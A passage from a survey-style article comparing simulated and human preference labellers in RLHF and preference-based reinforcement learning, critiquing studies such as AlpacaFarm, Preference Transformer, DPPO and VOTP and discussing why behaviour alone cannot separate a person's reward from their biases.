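| People | 55% |
| Single GPT-4 prompt | 50% |
| Noisy pool of 13 annotators | 43% |
| No preference training (starting model) | 44% |

Human graders saw no benefit from training on the noisy pool's labels. Simulated graders, however, scored PPO 10.1 points above the starting model, close to the 10.8 points that PPO gained when people supplied both the labels and the grades. AlpacaFarm therefore predicted fairly well how much PPO would gain from human labels.

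Noise cannot be the only reason, because the best model was trained on people's labels, which were also noisy. The simulated labels were somewhat noisier, and they also reflected the preferences of language models. The majority vote of four simulated annotators disagreed with that of four people on 38% of pairs. Some of this disagreement must come from pairs on which people are evenly split, since two panels of people would also disagree on those. The rest is a difference in preferences that a larger panel would not remove.

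Realistic noise therefore suits a developer who will retrain on human labels, but a company that plans to release the model it trained with the simulator needs labels that are as accurate and consistent as possible.

### Limits of the AlpacaFarm study

The study used one starting model and short instructions, not longer conversations. Its annotators were language models much more capable than the one they taught. Dubois and colleagues point out that a company building the most capable model of its day has no stronger model to use as an annotator.

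The human annotators also resembled the simulated ones more than ordinary crowdworkers would. Dubois and colleagues hired the 16 applicants who agreed most with the researchers' judgments on a 25-question test. They later removed one worker whose choices agreed with GPT-4's only about half the time. That worker may well have been clicking at random, but the same criterion would also have removed a careful worker with unusual tastes.

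People and simulated annotators also shared some biases. People preferred the longer answer 62% of the time, and simulated annotators 64%. They preferred answers containing a list 69% and 63% of the time, respectively. Training pushed the models towards these preferences, and the average answer grew from 278 characters for the starting model to 570 for best-of-16. Shared biases make the simulation more realistic, but they also mean researchers can't use either set of grades to tell how much of an improvement is only extra length.

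### Can newer models replace a human annotator?

All of AlpacaFarm's annotators date from 2023 or earlier. In *ALTRA-TEST*, Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026) tested 18 language models on 20 datasets of text, images, audio and video. They took three human labels for an item, replaced one with the model's label, and repeated this across the dataset to see whether agreement fell.

The test allows a small drop in agreement. Suppose three people score 0.40 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Their disagreement is 0.60, and the default rule allows it to grow by a tenth, to 0.66. The mixed panel must then score above 0.34 by a margin that sampling error is unlikely to explain.

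The language models passed in 71 of 201 combinations of model and dataset with the standard prompt, and in 95 when Omar and colleagues picked the best prompt for each model. The outcome depended mainly on the task, so a model that can replace an annotator on one dataset may fail on another.

A language model can pass the test without being a good simulated person. The test is based on the judgments that annotators share, so a model that makes fewer random errors than people passes more easily, and agreement went up in many of the successful cases. AlpacaFarm's flips would have made its annotators do worse on this test, even though the flips brought the simulation closer to the human results. Someone who chose annotators for a simulator by this test alone could easily end up with another version of the single GPT-4 prompt.

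### Varying β in a language model

A language model's judgments can also serve as the rewards in a teacher with an adjustable β. Shi, Cheng and colleagues (2025) did this in *DxHF* to test an interface for human annotators. DxHF breaks two long answers into short claims, fades the less relevant ones and draws links between matching claims.

In the simulation, a language model rated texts for helpfulness from 0 to 1, and the simulated annotator used the Bradley–Terry formula to choose between two answers based on their ratings, at values of β from 0 to 10. A baseline annotator rated each answer as a whole. The others rated each answer's claims one by one, and some ignored irrelevant claims or gave extra weight to linked ones. The test used 50 pairs of answers from a public dataset that records which answer a person preferred.

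When β was below 2, every claim-based annotator matched the recorded choices more often than the baseline did. Above 3, the benefit of a higher β levelled off for the claim-based annotators. Shi and colleagues concluded that breaking up a text helps most when the annotator is unreliable.

This result may partly be an effect of scale. Shi and colleagues describe an answer's rating as the average over its claims, but their formula adds the claims up. Suppose two answers have whole-text ratings of 0.7 and 0.5. At β = 2, the baseline annotator picks the better one 60% of the time. If each answer contains ten claims with the same ratings, the sums are 7 and 5, and the claim-based annotator picks the better one 98% of the time. The claim-based annotator is therefore far less noisy at the same β. Its advantage would be largest at low β and matter less as β grew, much as the simulation found. This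 objection doesn't apply if the program used averages.

Shi and colleagues also tested the interface on 160 people, each of whom judged five pairs with DxHF and five with a plain display. Their choices matched the recorded ones 66.3% of the time with DxHF and 61.6% without it (p = 0.03), though each comparison took an average of 18 seconds longer with DxHF. Excluding people who reported complete certainty raised the gain from 4.7 to 6.4 percentage points.

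This supports at least the direction of the simulation's prediction. It is weaker evidence that uncertain people benefit more, because Shi and colleagues do not test whether 6.4 points is reliably larger than 4.7. Feeling unsure also differs from having a low β, since a person can be confident and wrong.

A further study with 36 people compared the full interface with two reduced versions. Accuracy was 66.7% with every feature, 65.7% without the links and about 63% without the fading. The full version had also done better than the one without links in the simulation. But each human figure comes from only 108 judgments and has a standard error of about 4.5 points, so the order could be due to chance.

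### Risky choices

Adding noise to a language model's judgments makes it err more often, but not necessarily on the questions that people get wrong. Gambles are convenient for comparing the model's errors with people's, because an experimenter can calculate which option pays more on average. Results on gambles are only indirect evidence about annotators, who compare texts whose value can't be calculated.

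Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026), in *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, gave 20 language models and 360 people the same choices between pairs of gambles. The models fell into two groups. Reasoning models, such as GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, chose much like an agent that compares average payoffs, with correlations of 0.86 to 1. For conversational models, such as GPT-4.1, the correlations were below 0.5.

Neither group resembled people closely. Among the leading commercial and open models, Claude Haiku 4.5 matched people best, with a correlation of 0.42 between its choice rates and theirs. The gap would probably be smaller on everyday decisions, since the study used variations on only three pairs of gambles, similar to classic ones in which people are known to pass up the option with the best average payoff.

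Swapping the order of the two gambles, or describing them as losses instead of gains, also changed the conversational models' choices a great deal. People's choices were much steadier, and in this respect people were more like the reasoning models.

Ge and colleagues then fitted a model of choice in which β again measures how sharply choices follow value, with separate figures for gains and losses. They limited it to values between 0.01 and 1,000:

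| | β for gains | β for losses |
|---|---|---|
| People | 96 | 0.01 |
| GPT-4.1 | 205 | 0.01 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 27 | 42 |
| GPT-5.1 | 1,000 | 802 |

As a group, people were fairly consistent about gains but close to random about losses. Lowering a single β for GPT-5.1 would make its choices noisier for both, so it could match people's overall error rate but not how their errors divide between gains and losses. GPT-4.1 shows the human pattern in this table, but in the same fit it underweights small probabilities, which people overweight. Ge and colleagues warn against reading such fitted values as precise estimates. The human figures also pool 360 people, whose combined choices can look random even if each person is consistent.

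These results are a reason for caution about updating an old simulator with a newer model. Training in mathematical reasoning appeared to distinguish the two groups. A developer who replaced AlpacaFarm's annotators with reasoning models might get more consistent judgments but a less realistic simulation of human annotators.

### Learning from experience

People and language models can also reach the same average in different ways. In *LLM Agents Display Human Biases but Exhibit Distinct Learning Patterns*, Horowitz and Plonsky (2025) had 110 people and two small language models choose between two options for 100 rounds, and showed them the results of both options after each round. In one task, the safe option always gave 0 points. The risky option gave 1 point 90% of the time and lost 10 points otherwise, so it lost 0.1 points per round on average.

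| | People | Gemini 1.5 Flash | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chose the risky option | 71% | 74% | 90% |
| Picked whichever option had just paid more | 67% | 81% | 98% |

(The figures for the language models come from versions that received the full history with every question.)

Both models share the human tendency to act as if rare events were even rarer than they are. Gemini's averages are close to a person's, but the second row suggests a simpler rule, which is to choose whichever option would have paid more in the previous round. The risky option pays more in 90% of rounds, so following this rule means choosing it 90% of the time, as GPT-4o mini did.

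Language models and people reacted differently to a loss of 10 points. The models mostly avoided the risky option in the next round, then returned to it almost at once. People who had just taken the loss chose the risky option again 67% of the time. They were least cautious three rounds later, then became more cautious, as if they felt another loss was becoming due. People who had played safe and only watched the loss were more likely to try the risky option afterwards than if they had seen it pay out.

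Horowitz and Plonsky tested inexpensive models that are now old, so the last-outcome rule may not describe current ones. The methodological point holds whichever model is used, because an annotator who labels hundreds of pairs in a session may also react to earlier pairs, and a simulation that matches only the overall error rate would leave this out.

Larger models differ from people in other ways. *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared five of them with 120 people in the Iowa Gambling Task, where players draw cards from four decks and must learn which decks pay in the long run. All five models outscored people and followed what they had learned more consistently. In a separate betting game with known odds, people staked more as the odds improved, while o4-mini and DeepSeek-R1 staked about 90% whatever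 the odds.

The Iowa results also show how a pool of models can give a false impression of realism. By the end of the game, people drew about equally from the two good decks. GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini favoured one, while o4-mini and DeepSeek-R1 favoured the other. Mixing the five could produce an even split like the human one, although none behaves like a typical person. AlpacaFarm's pool carries a similar risk, because most of the disagreement among its annotators came from differences between GPT-4, ChatGPT and Davinci003.

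### Training a simulator on human choices

A language model can learn human errors from records of people's choices, instead of relying on prompts and random flips. For *Cross-Centaur*, Asano, Suganuma and colleagues (2026) collected 261,551 decisions from 591 people across twelve psychological tasks, including gambles, learning from rewards and sharing money. They trained a language model to predict a person's choices in one task from the same person's choices in another.

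The trained model predicted the choices of people it had not seen before better than ordinary language models did. In the reward-learning tasks, its loss was 0.81 when it had earlier choices from the same task, compared with 0.93 for Qwen3-8B, an untuned model (lower is better). Letting Qwen3-8B reason before it answered raised its loss to 1.68, so working out a sensible answer evidently did not help it predict what a person would do.

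This approach could give each simulated annotator stable habits, whereas AlpacaFarm draws a new annotator and a new coin toss for each label. But it would need records that link many choices to the same person, which public preference datasets often lack. None of Asano and colleagues' twelve tasks involved comparing texts, so they have not shown that a model trained this way would make a better annotator than a prompted one.

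## Comparisons with human teachers in control tasks

For texts, Dubois and colleagues could check their simulator's ranking of training methods against a human ranking. In control tasks, only a few teams have trained the same algorithm on both human and simulated labels, and their simulated teacher was the oracle. The results depend on whether the simulated teacher is judged by label agreement, equal performance or ranking agreement.

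### Fifty judges for every pair

Metcalf and colleagues made the most detailed study of a single algorithm. It was similar to PEBBLE, but its reward model also learned how the robot's movements unfold. They trained agents to make a simulated two-legged robot stand, walk or run. For each task, some agents learned from crowd labels, some from oracle labels and some directly from the ground-truth reward.

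Labelling took place in ten rounds, 20,000 training steps apart. In each round, fifty people compared each of 200 pairs of clips after reading a short description of the task. The majority answer became the pair's label, and the reward model learned from 100 of the 200 pairs. The last labels arrived at step 190,000, but the agents continued training until step 500,000.

The first round allows the fairest comparison. The robot had received no feedback yet, so the same clips served for all three tasks and both teachers. In later rounds, each agent produced its own clips. Metcalf and colleagues trained agents for 20,000 steps on the first-round labels alone:

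| Task | Label agreement | Normalised return, crowd labels | Normalised return, oracle labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stand | 71% | 0.66 | 0.54 |
| Walk | 75% | 0.87 | 0.69 |
| Run | 58% | 1.01 | 0.96 |

The robot learned better from the crowd than from the oracle on every task, even though it was graded with the same reward that the oracle used. Metcalf and colleagues think the crowd's ties made the difference, but they did not test an oracle that declares ties, so the explanation remains a guess. It fits the B-Pref result in which PEBBLE learned more from the Equal teacher than from the oracle on Quadruped. Ties also lower the agreement between the crowd's labels and the oracle's, because the oracle never declared a tie.

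Label agreement was a poor guide to performance. The two teachers agreed least about running, where the returns were closest, and most about walking, where they were furthest apart. The running result may be partly an artefact. Scores are measured against the return of a directly trained agent, and running is hard enough that this agent had probably learned little after 20,000 steps, so another agent could score close to 1 while having learned almost nothing.

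Metcalf and colleagues also tested whether it helps to train only on pairs where people agreed. The 100 pairs with the highest agreement gave returns of 0.55 for standing, 0.56 for walking and 1.08 for running, while 100 random pairs gave 0.66, 0.87 and 1.01. The 100 most disputed pairs gave the lowest returns on all three tasks, at 0.44, 0.49 and 0.87. A reward model probably needs some close pairs to learn the size of small differences, so discarding every disputed label can remove useful information along with the errors.

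### The gap that opened after the last labels

Over the full training run, the crowd's early advantage disappeared and the oracle finished ahead:

| Task | Crowd, to step 190,000 | Oracle, to step 190,000 | Crowd, after | Oracle, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stand | 0.59 | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.96 |
| Walk | 0.56 | 0.54 | 0.80 | 0.91 |
| Run | 0.40 | 0.42 | 0.53 | 0.60 |

Metcalf and colleagues suggest that people can no longer guide the robot well once its attempts come close to the target. The reward model then receives little information to help the agent choose between good and very good behaviour.

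Some of their data suggest the opposite. They measured agreement among annotators with Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 for the agreement expected by chance and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa rose from about 0.1 in the first round to 0.45 in the last, which they take as a sign that the comparisons became easier. The crowd's agreement with the oracle fell in the last two rounds for walking but rose slightly for standing, which had by far the largest gap in performance.

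At least two other explanations fit the standing task better. People may have agreed about what good standing looks like but disagreed with the person who wrote the reward. The agent could then score poorly even if it had learned what people wanted. Alternatively, the crowd's labels may have been good enough for the clips people saw, but the agent may then have spent 310,000 steps exploiting whatever the reward model had missed. Christiano and colleagues saw this kind of failure when they stopped collecting labels early. Further rounds of labelling would help separate the two explanations, since new labels could correct a faulty reward model but would not change what people wanted.

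The walking task shows how hard the task reward is to interpret. Still frames of the agent that the crowd taught to walk show both feet off the ground at one point, so it is actually running. The reward doesn't indicate whether people wanted this, tolerated it or failed to notice. Asking people to judge the finished agents would have helped, but the study evaluated them only by task reward.

### How far the walker results reach

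The ten runs for each task must have shared essentially one set of human labels, from which Metcalf and colleagues drew different samples of 100. Labelling one batch of 200 pairs for each task and round, with fifty people per pair, takes 3 × 10 × 200 × 50 = 300,000 judgments, and the participants gave about 280,000 in total. The standard deviations across runs are small (0.03 for late standing with either teacher), but they do not show how much the result would change with another crowd.

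A majority vote of fifty annotators is also much more reliable than a typical annotator, so a project with one annotator per pair should expect noisier labels and perhaps a larger gap.

Metcalf and colleagues conclude that their results justify using simulated labels to develop algorithms and to test which components matter. They show that one algorithm can learn from both simulated and human labels. But they tested no other algorithm, so they could not check whether a developer choosing between two versions would pick the same one with the oracle's labels as with people's.

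### A reward model that takes context into account

Several algorithms appear in a comparison by Kim, Park and colleagues (2023), in *Preference Transformer*, which introduces a reward model of that name. The usual reward model scores each step from the current state and action alone, then gives every step equal weight. Preference Transformer drops both assumptions:

P(A preferred to B) = exp(Σ w(t) · r(t)) / [exp(Σ w(t) · r(t)) + exp(Σ w′(t) · r′(t))],

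where r(t) and w(t) are the reward and weight of step t in segment A, and r′(t) and w′(t) are those in segment B. The reward at each step can depend on everything that has happened in the clip so far. The weight can depend on the whole clip, including what comes later. Within each clip, the weights add up to 1.

In the SimTeacher example, segment A has rewards of 3, 1 and 0, and segment B has rewards of 0, 1 and 2. With equal weights, A scores 1.33 and B scores 1. With weights of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7, A scores 0.5 and B scores 1.6. A myopic teacher also gives later steps more weight, but it applies the same discount to every segment. Preference Transformer can put most of the weight on the moment a robot falls over, whenever that happens. In one trained model, the weights rose sharply when a robot turned towards its goal and when another flipped over.

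The weights help only to explain the labels. When the agent later learns from the reward model, it receives r(t) without them.

Kim and colleagues compared Preference Transformer with the usual reward model and with an LSTM, an older network that uses past steps but weights them equally. They used offline reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from a fixed set of recordings instead of acting in the environment. A human and a simulated teacher can therefore label the same clips throughout, which removes a difficulty in the walker study. The tasks were AntMaze, in which a four-legged robot must reach a goal in a maze, two walking or hopping robots, and a robot arm that lifts a cube or moves a can.

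### What the simulated teacher missed in the maze

The simulated and human teachers in this study often disagreed. In one AntMaze pair, the oracle preferred the clip in which the robot was closer to the goal, even though the robot had flipped over, while the human preferred the other clip. In another pair, the human considered which way the robot was heading, but the oracle did not.

Neither disagreement looks like a human error. The scoring rule left out something that mattered, and no setting of β, ε or γ would add it. The human teachers were the researchers themselves, working from written instructions to mark down a robot that had fallen or was heading away from the goal, even if it was closer. A program could follow much of that rule if it had access to the robot's posture and direction, so the comparison is partly between two scoring rules rather than between a person and a program.

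According to the paper, the AntMaze task reward is zero until the robot is close to its goal. Two clips far from the goal would then have equal totals, and the oracle would have no basis for preferring the one with the robot nearer the goal. The oracle presumably used some measure of distance that the paper's description omits.

### Did the methods keep their order?

The table gives average scores for each group of four datasets. For the maze and walking tasks, 0 corresponds to random behaviour and 100 to expert behaviour. For the arm tasks, the score is the percentage of successful attempts.

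| Tasks and teacher | Usual reward model | LSTM | Preference Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| AntMaze, simulated | 26.3 | 39.0 | 50.0 |
| AntMaze, human | 20.2 | 24.3 | 49.4 |
| Walking and hopping, simulated | 79.6 | 85.6 | 80.1 |
| Walking and hopping, human | 62.4 | 71.0 | 83.7 |
| Robot arm, simulated | 77.3 | 73.4 | 77.6 |
| Robot arm, human | 72.8 | 68.7 | 74.7 |

Averaged over the three groups, the methods rank in the same order with both teachers. Preference Transformer scores 69.2 with either one. The LSTM falls from 66.0 with the oracle's simulated labels to 54.7 with human labels, and the usual reward model falls from 61.1 to 51.8. Preference Transformer's lead over the LSTM is therefore about 3 points with the oracle and about 15 with humans. A developer who rejected the more complicated model because 3 points seemed too small a gain would have made a mistake.

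The LSTM scored highest on the walking and hopping group with simulated labels, and Preference Transformer scored highest with human labels. This reversal depends on one of the four datasets, a hopping task on which the ranking of the three methods with simulated labels was the reverse of their ranking with human labels. Scores on that dataset had standard deviations of 24 to 38 points over eight runs. Without that dataset, the three methods rank in the same order with both types of labels.

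The group averages hide more disagreement. Three methods can be paired in three ways, so the twelve datasets provide 36 head-to-head comparisons. One is a tie in simulation, with two entries identical down to the standard deviation, which may be a copying slip. In the other 35, the simulated and human labels favoured the same method 24 times:

| Tasks | Comparisons with the same winner |
|---|---|
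| AntMaze | 11 of 11 |
| Walking and hopping | 7 of 12 |
| Robot arm | 6 of 12 |

On the robot-arm datasets, the winning method with simulated teachers matched the winner with human teachers no more often than random guessing would. The methods often scored within a few points of one another, so many of these results probably reflect chance. In AntMaze, many of the differences were large, and the winner with simulated teachers matched the winner with human teachers in every comparison.

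Kim and colleagues go further, concluding that tests with simulated teachers can mislead and that the field needs a new benchmark. The evidence supports the first claim well if the aim is to estimate how well a method will work with people. It is more favourable to simulation for choosing between methods, at least when results are averaged over many tasks.

These grades also come from the task's own reward, but Kim and colleagues made one check that does not depend on it. They compared clips of trained AntMaze agents without knowing which method had produced them, and they preferred Preference Transformer's agents to those of the other two methods. All of these agents had learned from human labels, so the check does not show how people would have rated agents trained on the oracle's labels.

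### The same reward model with another learning algorithm

*Direct Preference-based Policy Optimization without Reward Modeling* (An, Lee and colleagues, 2023) provides a second comparison of methods. It introduces DPPO, which trains a policy without learning a reward. DPPO first trains a network to predict which of two clips a person would prefer, then uses the predictions to label a large set of recordings. The policy learns to choose actions like those in the preferred clips and unlike those in the rejected ones.

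They compared DPPO with two versions of Preference Transformer. Both versions use the same kind of reward model, but one then trains the agent with an offline algorithm called IQL and the other with one called CQL. With human labels, the average scores were:

| Tasks | Preference Transformer with CQL | Preference Transformer with IQL | DPPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walking, running and hopping | 62.2 | 67.8 | 78.8 |
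| Robot hand with a pen | 25.0 | 48.0 | 75.7 |
| Robot arm in a kitchen | 13.2 | 44.1 | 51.0 |

When An and colleagues replaced the human labels with the oracle's, DPPO and the IQL version performed about as well as before, but the CQL version did much worse. DPPO still had the best average. Since the CQL version was already last with human labels, the ranking of the three methods probably stayed the same.

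The sharp fall is hard to attribute to the reward model alone, because the IQL version learned its rewards in the same way and was hardly affected. The effect of changing the teacher must also depend on the algorithm that uses the rewards. Testing several reward models with one such algorithm may therefore be a poor guide to how human labels would affect their results with another.

In Kim and colleagues' walking tasks, the weaker methods scored higher with simulated labels than with human ones, but here the weakest method scored lower with simulated labels. A developer therefore cannot correct a simulated score by subtracting a fixed amount for human imperfection.

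Scores can differ as much between laboratories as between human and simulated teachers. Kim et al. and An et al. both trained Preference Transformer with IQL on the same published human labels for a hopping dataset of mixed quality. Kim et al. report a score of 84.5, while An et al., who used the original code for the reward model, report 59.7. Replacing the human labels with simulated ones changed Kim et al.'s score by only about ten points. An et al.'s five runs had a standard deviation of 26, so chance may account for part of the discrepancy.

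An and colleagues also left out AntMaze because they found a fault in it. The recordings come from a robot that received a new goal on each attempt, but the test environment always uses the same goal. When they corrected this, the scores of agents trained with IQL on the true reward fell from 55–66 to 2–15. The fault applies equally to both kinds of teacher, so it does not explain why the rankings agreed so well in AntMaze. However, the best evidence of ranking agreement still comes from a task in which the training data and the test had different goals.

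### Ten labels instead of hundreds

The newest comparison, *Video-Based Optimal Transport for Feedback-Efficient Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, tests VOTP, a method that starts from only about ten labelled pairs of clips. A network pre-trained on videos of human activities converts every clip into a list of numbers, which VOTP uses to match unlabelled clips to similar labelled ones. It then copies the preferences to up to 50,000 further pairs.

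The human labels for the walking and hopping tasks came from Kim and colleagues' collection. Four people with no background in robotics labelled the robot-arm tasks. The average score of 75.5 with human labels and 78.6 with simulated ones covers these seven datasets:

| Dataset | Simulated teacher | Human teachers |
|---|---|---|
| Hopper, medium and expert recordings | 105.7 | 109.3 |
| Walker, mixed recordings | 66.3 | 59.4 |
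| Walker, medium and expert recordings | 108.1 | 90.8 |
| Door opening | 84.0 | 85.6 |
| Drawer opening | 71.2 | 70.4 |
| Plate sliding | 57.6 | 55.9 |
| Sweeping into a hole | 57.6 | 56.8 |

The last two rows of the simulated column show the same average, and the paper also prints the same standard deviation, 5.4, for both. The repeated standard deviation seems to be a small error, because two other tables in the paper list the same averages but give 7.4 as the standard deviation for the sweeping task. The overall average of 78.6 is correct for the scores listed.

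The second walker dataset accounts for more than three-quarters of the difference between the two averages. On the other six datasets, the averages are 73.7 with the simulated teacher and 72.9 with people.

The comparison also omits a dataset of mixed-quality recordings from a hopping task. On this dataset, simulated labels remained ineffective for the competing methods even in large numbers, so the main experiments used human labels instead. The average therefore leaves out a case in which the choice of teacher apparently mattered a great deal. However, Kim and colleagues had obtained good results from simulated labels on the same dataset, where all three of their methods scored higher with the oracle than with people. The two teams used different settings and learning methods, but neither paper explains the contradiction.

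### What an agent can score without any labels

An agent trained offline can behave quite well even if its labels are uninformative. IQL keeps the agent close to the recorded behaviour, so if half the recordings come from an expert, the agent can pick up much of the expert's skill by imitation. The VOTP paper measures this by running IQL with every reward set to zero. On the walker dataset with expert recordings, this agent scored 100.7, compared with 109.9 for one trained on the true reward.

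VOTP's score of 90.8 with human labels is worse than learning from no reward at all. This is probably because it had so few labels, since one misleading answer in ten can be copied to thousands of other labels. With 100 labels from the same human collection, all three of Kim and colleagues' methods scored between 108 and 110 on that dataset, so people's preferences about walking were evidently not the problem.

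But the close match that Kim and colleagues found between teachers on this dataset is not strong evidence for the simulation either. An agent without any reward information scores 100.7, so the teachers' scores could hardly have differed much.

Averaged over the seven datasets in the VOTP comparison, the agent scored 54.2 with zero rewards, 75.5 with human labels, and 78.6 with simulated labels from an oracle. Human labels therefore produced about 87% of the improvement that simulated labels did (21.3 points versus 24.4). The ratio of the raw averages, 96%, overstates this share because it includes the score the agent gets with zero rewards.

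### The human comparisons side by side

All four studies used an oracle as the simulated teacher. For each study, the table lists how many methods it trained with both human and simulated labels and how well the simulation met each standard of realism.

| Study | Methods compared | Label agreement | Equal performance | Ranking agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metcalf and colleagues | 1 | 58% to 75% in the first round | Yes until labelling stopped, then no | Not tested |
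| Kim and colleagues | 3 | Frequent disagreement | Yes on average for Preference Transformer, no for the other two | Yes on the overall average and in two of three task groups |
| An and colleagues | 3 | Not reported | Yes for two methods, no for the third | Same winner, probably the same order |
| VOTP | 1 | Not reported | Close on most datasets, clearly not on one | Not tested |

The evidence on ranking comes from two studies that each compare three methods, including Preference Transformer. Three methods can finish in only six orders, so one matching order would happen by chance one time in six. In both studies, the researchers supplied some or all of the human labels, so neither is a test with ordinary annotators.

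*Uni-RLHF* (2024) would make a larger test easier to run, as it provides an annotation platform, reusable sets of crowdsourced labels and a collection of offline learning methods. It also warns that when human labels replace scripted ones, final performance can vary significantly with the experimental set-up and the number of annotators. A ranking obtained from one group of people might therefore need checking with another.

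### Do irrational teachers predict human rankings better?

The case for adding errors to the oracle depends on whether the errors bring simulated results closer to those from human teachers. A limited search, mainly of papers from 2025 onwards, found no control-task study that tests whether irrational simulated teachers are better than the oracle at predicting how algorithms rank when trained on human labels. Such a study would have to train several algorithms separately on labels from people, the oracle and at least one irrational teacher.

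Researchers nevertheless often add errors to make simulated labels more realistic. *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* alters 16% or 28% of its simulated labels so that they resemble human ones, and notes that earlier work often did the same to make simulated results more credible.

Adding errors to a simulated teacher can easily make it agree less with people. In the first round of the walker study, the oracle's labels for walking matched the crowd's 75% of the time. If an experimenter altered 16% of the oracle's labels at random, the match would fall to about 67%, and at 28% it would fall to about 61%, ignoring ties. Errors could raise the match only if they tended to fall on the same pairs where people depart from the reward.

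A simulated teacher can match human labels less often than another and still rank algorithms more accurately. In AlpacaFarm, the noisy annotators agreed with people less often than a single GPT-4 prompt did, but showed more accurately which methods worked best. Nobody appears to have shown the same for control tasks. The closest result is Knox and colleagues' delivery study, in which a teacher that added up rewards would have ranked two algorithms in the wrong order. The remedy there was to change the rule for judging clips, not to raise the error rate.

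The errors that human teachers made in these studies give some indication of which ones to simulate. B-Pref's Equal teacher declares ties, as the crowd did in the walker task. But none of B-Pref's six teachers would penalize a robot for lying on its back unless the ground-truth reward did.

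## Designing a simulation and knowing its limits

Nobody has yet tested whether irrational teachers predict human rankings better than the oracle does. Until someone does, experimenters who use these teachers rely on the design of their test, which can have flaws that more runs or a better value of ε will not fix.

### Circular tests

An algorithm has an unfair advantage when the simulated teacher follows the formula that the algorithm assumes. Knox and colleagues found this with total reward and regret, but a much smaller mismatch can have the same effect. Suppose the true totals of two segments differ by 3 and two algorithms have unlimited labels. One assumes the plain Bradley–Terry model. The other assumes, as Christiano and colleagues did, that people answer at random 10% of the time. The table shows the difference in reward that each would infer:

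| Teacher | Plain algorithm | Algorithm that allows for random answers |
|---|---|---|
| Plain Bradley–Terry | 3.0 | no upper limit |
| Bradley–Terry with 10% random answers | 2.3 | 3.0 |

Each algorithm recovers the exact gap between two segments when the teacher behaves as it assumes. The plain teacher picks the better segment 95.3% of the time, but the second algorithm's formula never gives a choice more than a 95% chance, so that algorithm fits the plain teacher's choices best with an infinitely large gap. B-Pref's Stoc teacher is the plain kind, so a test that used only Stoc would favour the plain algorithm.

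Research on telephone booking systems has measured how misleading a circular test can be. In *Effects of the User Model on Simulation-Based Learning of Dialogue Strategies*, Schatzmann, Stuttle and colleagues built three simulated callers from the same 697 recorded conversations. The simplest caller chose each reply based only on the system's last question, while the most elaborate also had a goal and a memory. A program then learned a flight-booking strategy from each caller.

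The strategy learned from the simplest simulated caller scored 129.9 when tested on that caller, but only 62.9 with the most elaborate one. The best handwritten strategy had scored 108.2 in the recorded conversations, so the first test alone would have made the learned strategy look much better. Testing on the simplest caller also did little to distinguish the three learned strategies, which all scored about the same. Strategies learned from the two better callers still performed well when the team switched callers, which is a reason to test every algorithm on a teacher it did not learn from. However, switching callers only compares one simulation with another, and all three callers could share a fault.

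### Why behaviour cannot separate reward from bias

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that people's biases cannot be identified from behaviour alone. They describe a person by a reward and a planner, which turns the reward into actions and includes every bias. Observers see only the actions, and many combinations of reward and planner produce the same ones. An experimenter who hopes to avoid circularity by measuring people's biases and building them into the teacher therefore needs more than behavioural data.

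Recall the fork with a small prize one step to the left and a large prize four steps to the right. Somebody goes left. All of these explanations fit:

| Small prize | Large prize | How the person plans |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4 | rationally |
| 1 | 4 | short-sightedly, with γ = 0.6 |
| −5 | −4 | perversely, always choosing the worst option |
| 0 | 0 | not at all; goes left by habit |

A further observation can rule out some of these explanations. If the large prize were only one step away, the short-sighted person would go right and the rational one would still go left. But no observation can distinguish the rational person from the perverse one, because reversing both the sign of every reward and the planner leaves every action unchanged in any task. No observation can rule out the habit explanation either, since an observer can extend the habit to cover whatever the person does next.

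The usual way to choose between explanations that fit equally well is to take the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the reward and planner. The perverse explanation needs only a couple of extra minus signs, so it is almost as simple as the rational one. In a talk on the result, Armstrong adds that the simplest explanations of human behaviour tend to be ones like "humans are fully rational", which would make every mistake a deliberate choice.

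They also argue that the explanation most people would accept is more complicated than these. It would have to specify, for instance, why irrelevant numbers affect what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. This part is a conjecture and open to doubt, because if people's goals and biases produce their behaviour, a program containing both might be the shortest way to reproduce it, however long it is. Even then, the version with the signs reversed would be nearly as short.

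Armstrong and Mindermann accept that nobody believes the perverse explanation, but they point out that rejecting it requires an assumption about people that no amount of observation could establish. The practical question is how much one has to assume. In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) tried two sets of assumptions. Both include the assumption that a person plans in the same way across similar tasks. One adds that the person is close to rational, and the other adds that the observer already knows the reward in some of the tasks.

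In the second version, a neural network uses the tasks with known rewards to learn how the person plans. The algorithm then looks for the rewards that would explain the person's behaviour in the remaining tasks. Learning the planner could work better than assuming the wrong bias, but a neural network only approximates planning, and the errors from this approximation were much larger than the gain. Shah and colleagues recommend combining learning from data with what is already known about human biases.

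### What this means for calibrating a teacher

In a simulation, the experimenter writes the reward and the bias separately, so it is clear which is which. But if the bias is supposed to match people's, the experimenter has to distinguish reward from bias in human behavior, which is difficult. AlpacaFarm's human annotators, for instance, tended to prefer longer answers. An experimenter could reproduce this with a teacher whose ground-truth reward includes a bonus for length, or with one whose reward ignores length but whose judgment is biased towards it.

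A simulated teacher whose reward includes length and one that is merely biased toward length can give identical labels, yet a different algorithm may be better for each. Suppose algorithm X learns the preference for length and algorithm Y corrects for it. X does better with the first teacher, and Y does better with the second. More comparisons of the same kind would not help the experimenter decide between the two teachers.

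The best available remedy is to calibrate on tasks where the goal is fixed in advance, as Ghosal and colleagues did when they fitted β. This assumes that people adopt the assigned goal and that they make similar errors when they pursue their own. Shah and colleagues consider the second assumption strong, because people probably use different rules of thumb for different tasks. An error rate measured on a delivery game may be little help in predicting how the same people would judge medical advice.

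Behaviour alone also cannot reveal exactly how a teacher is biased, which Chan and colleagues needed to know to learn more from biased teachers than from rational ones.

### When there is no settled preference

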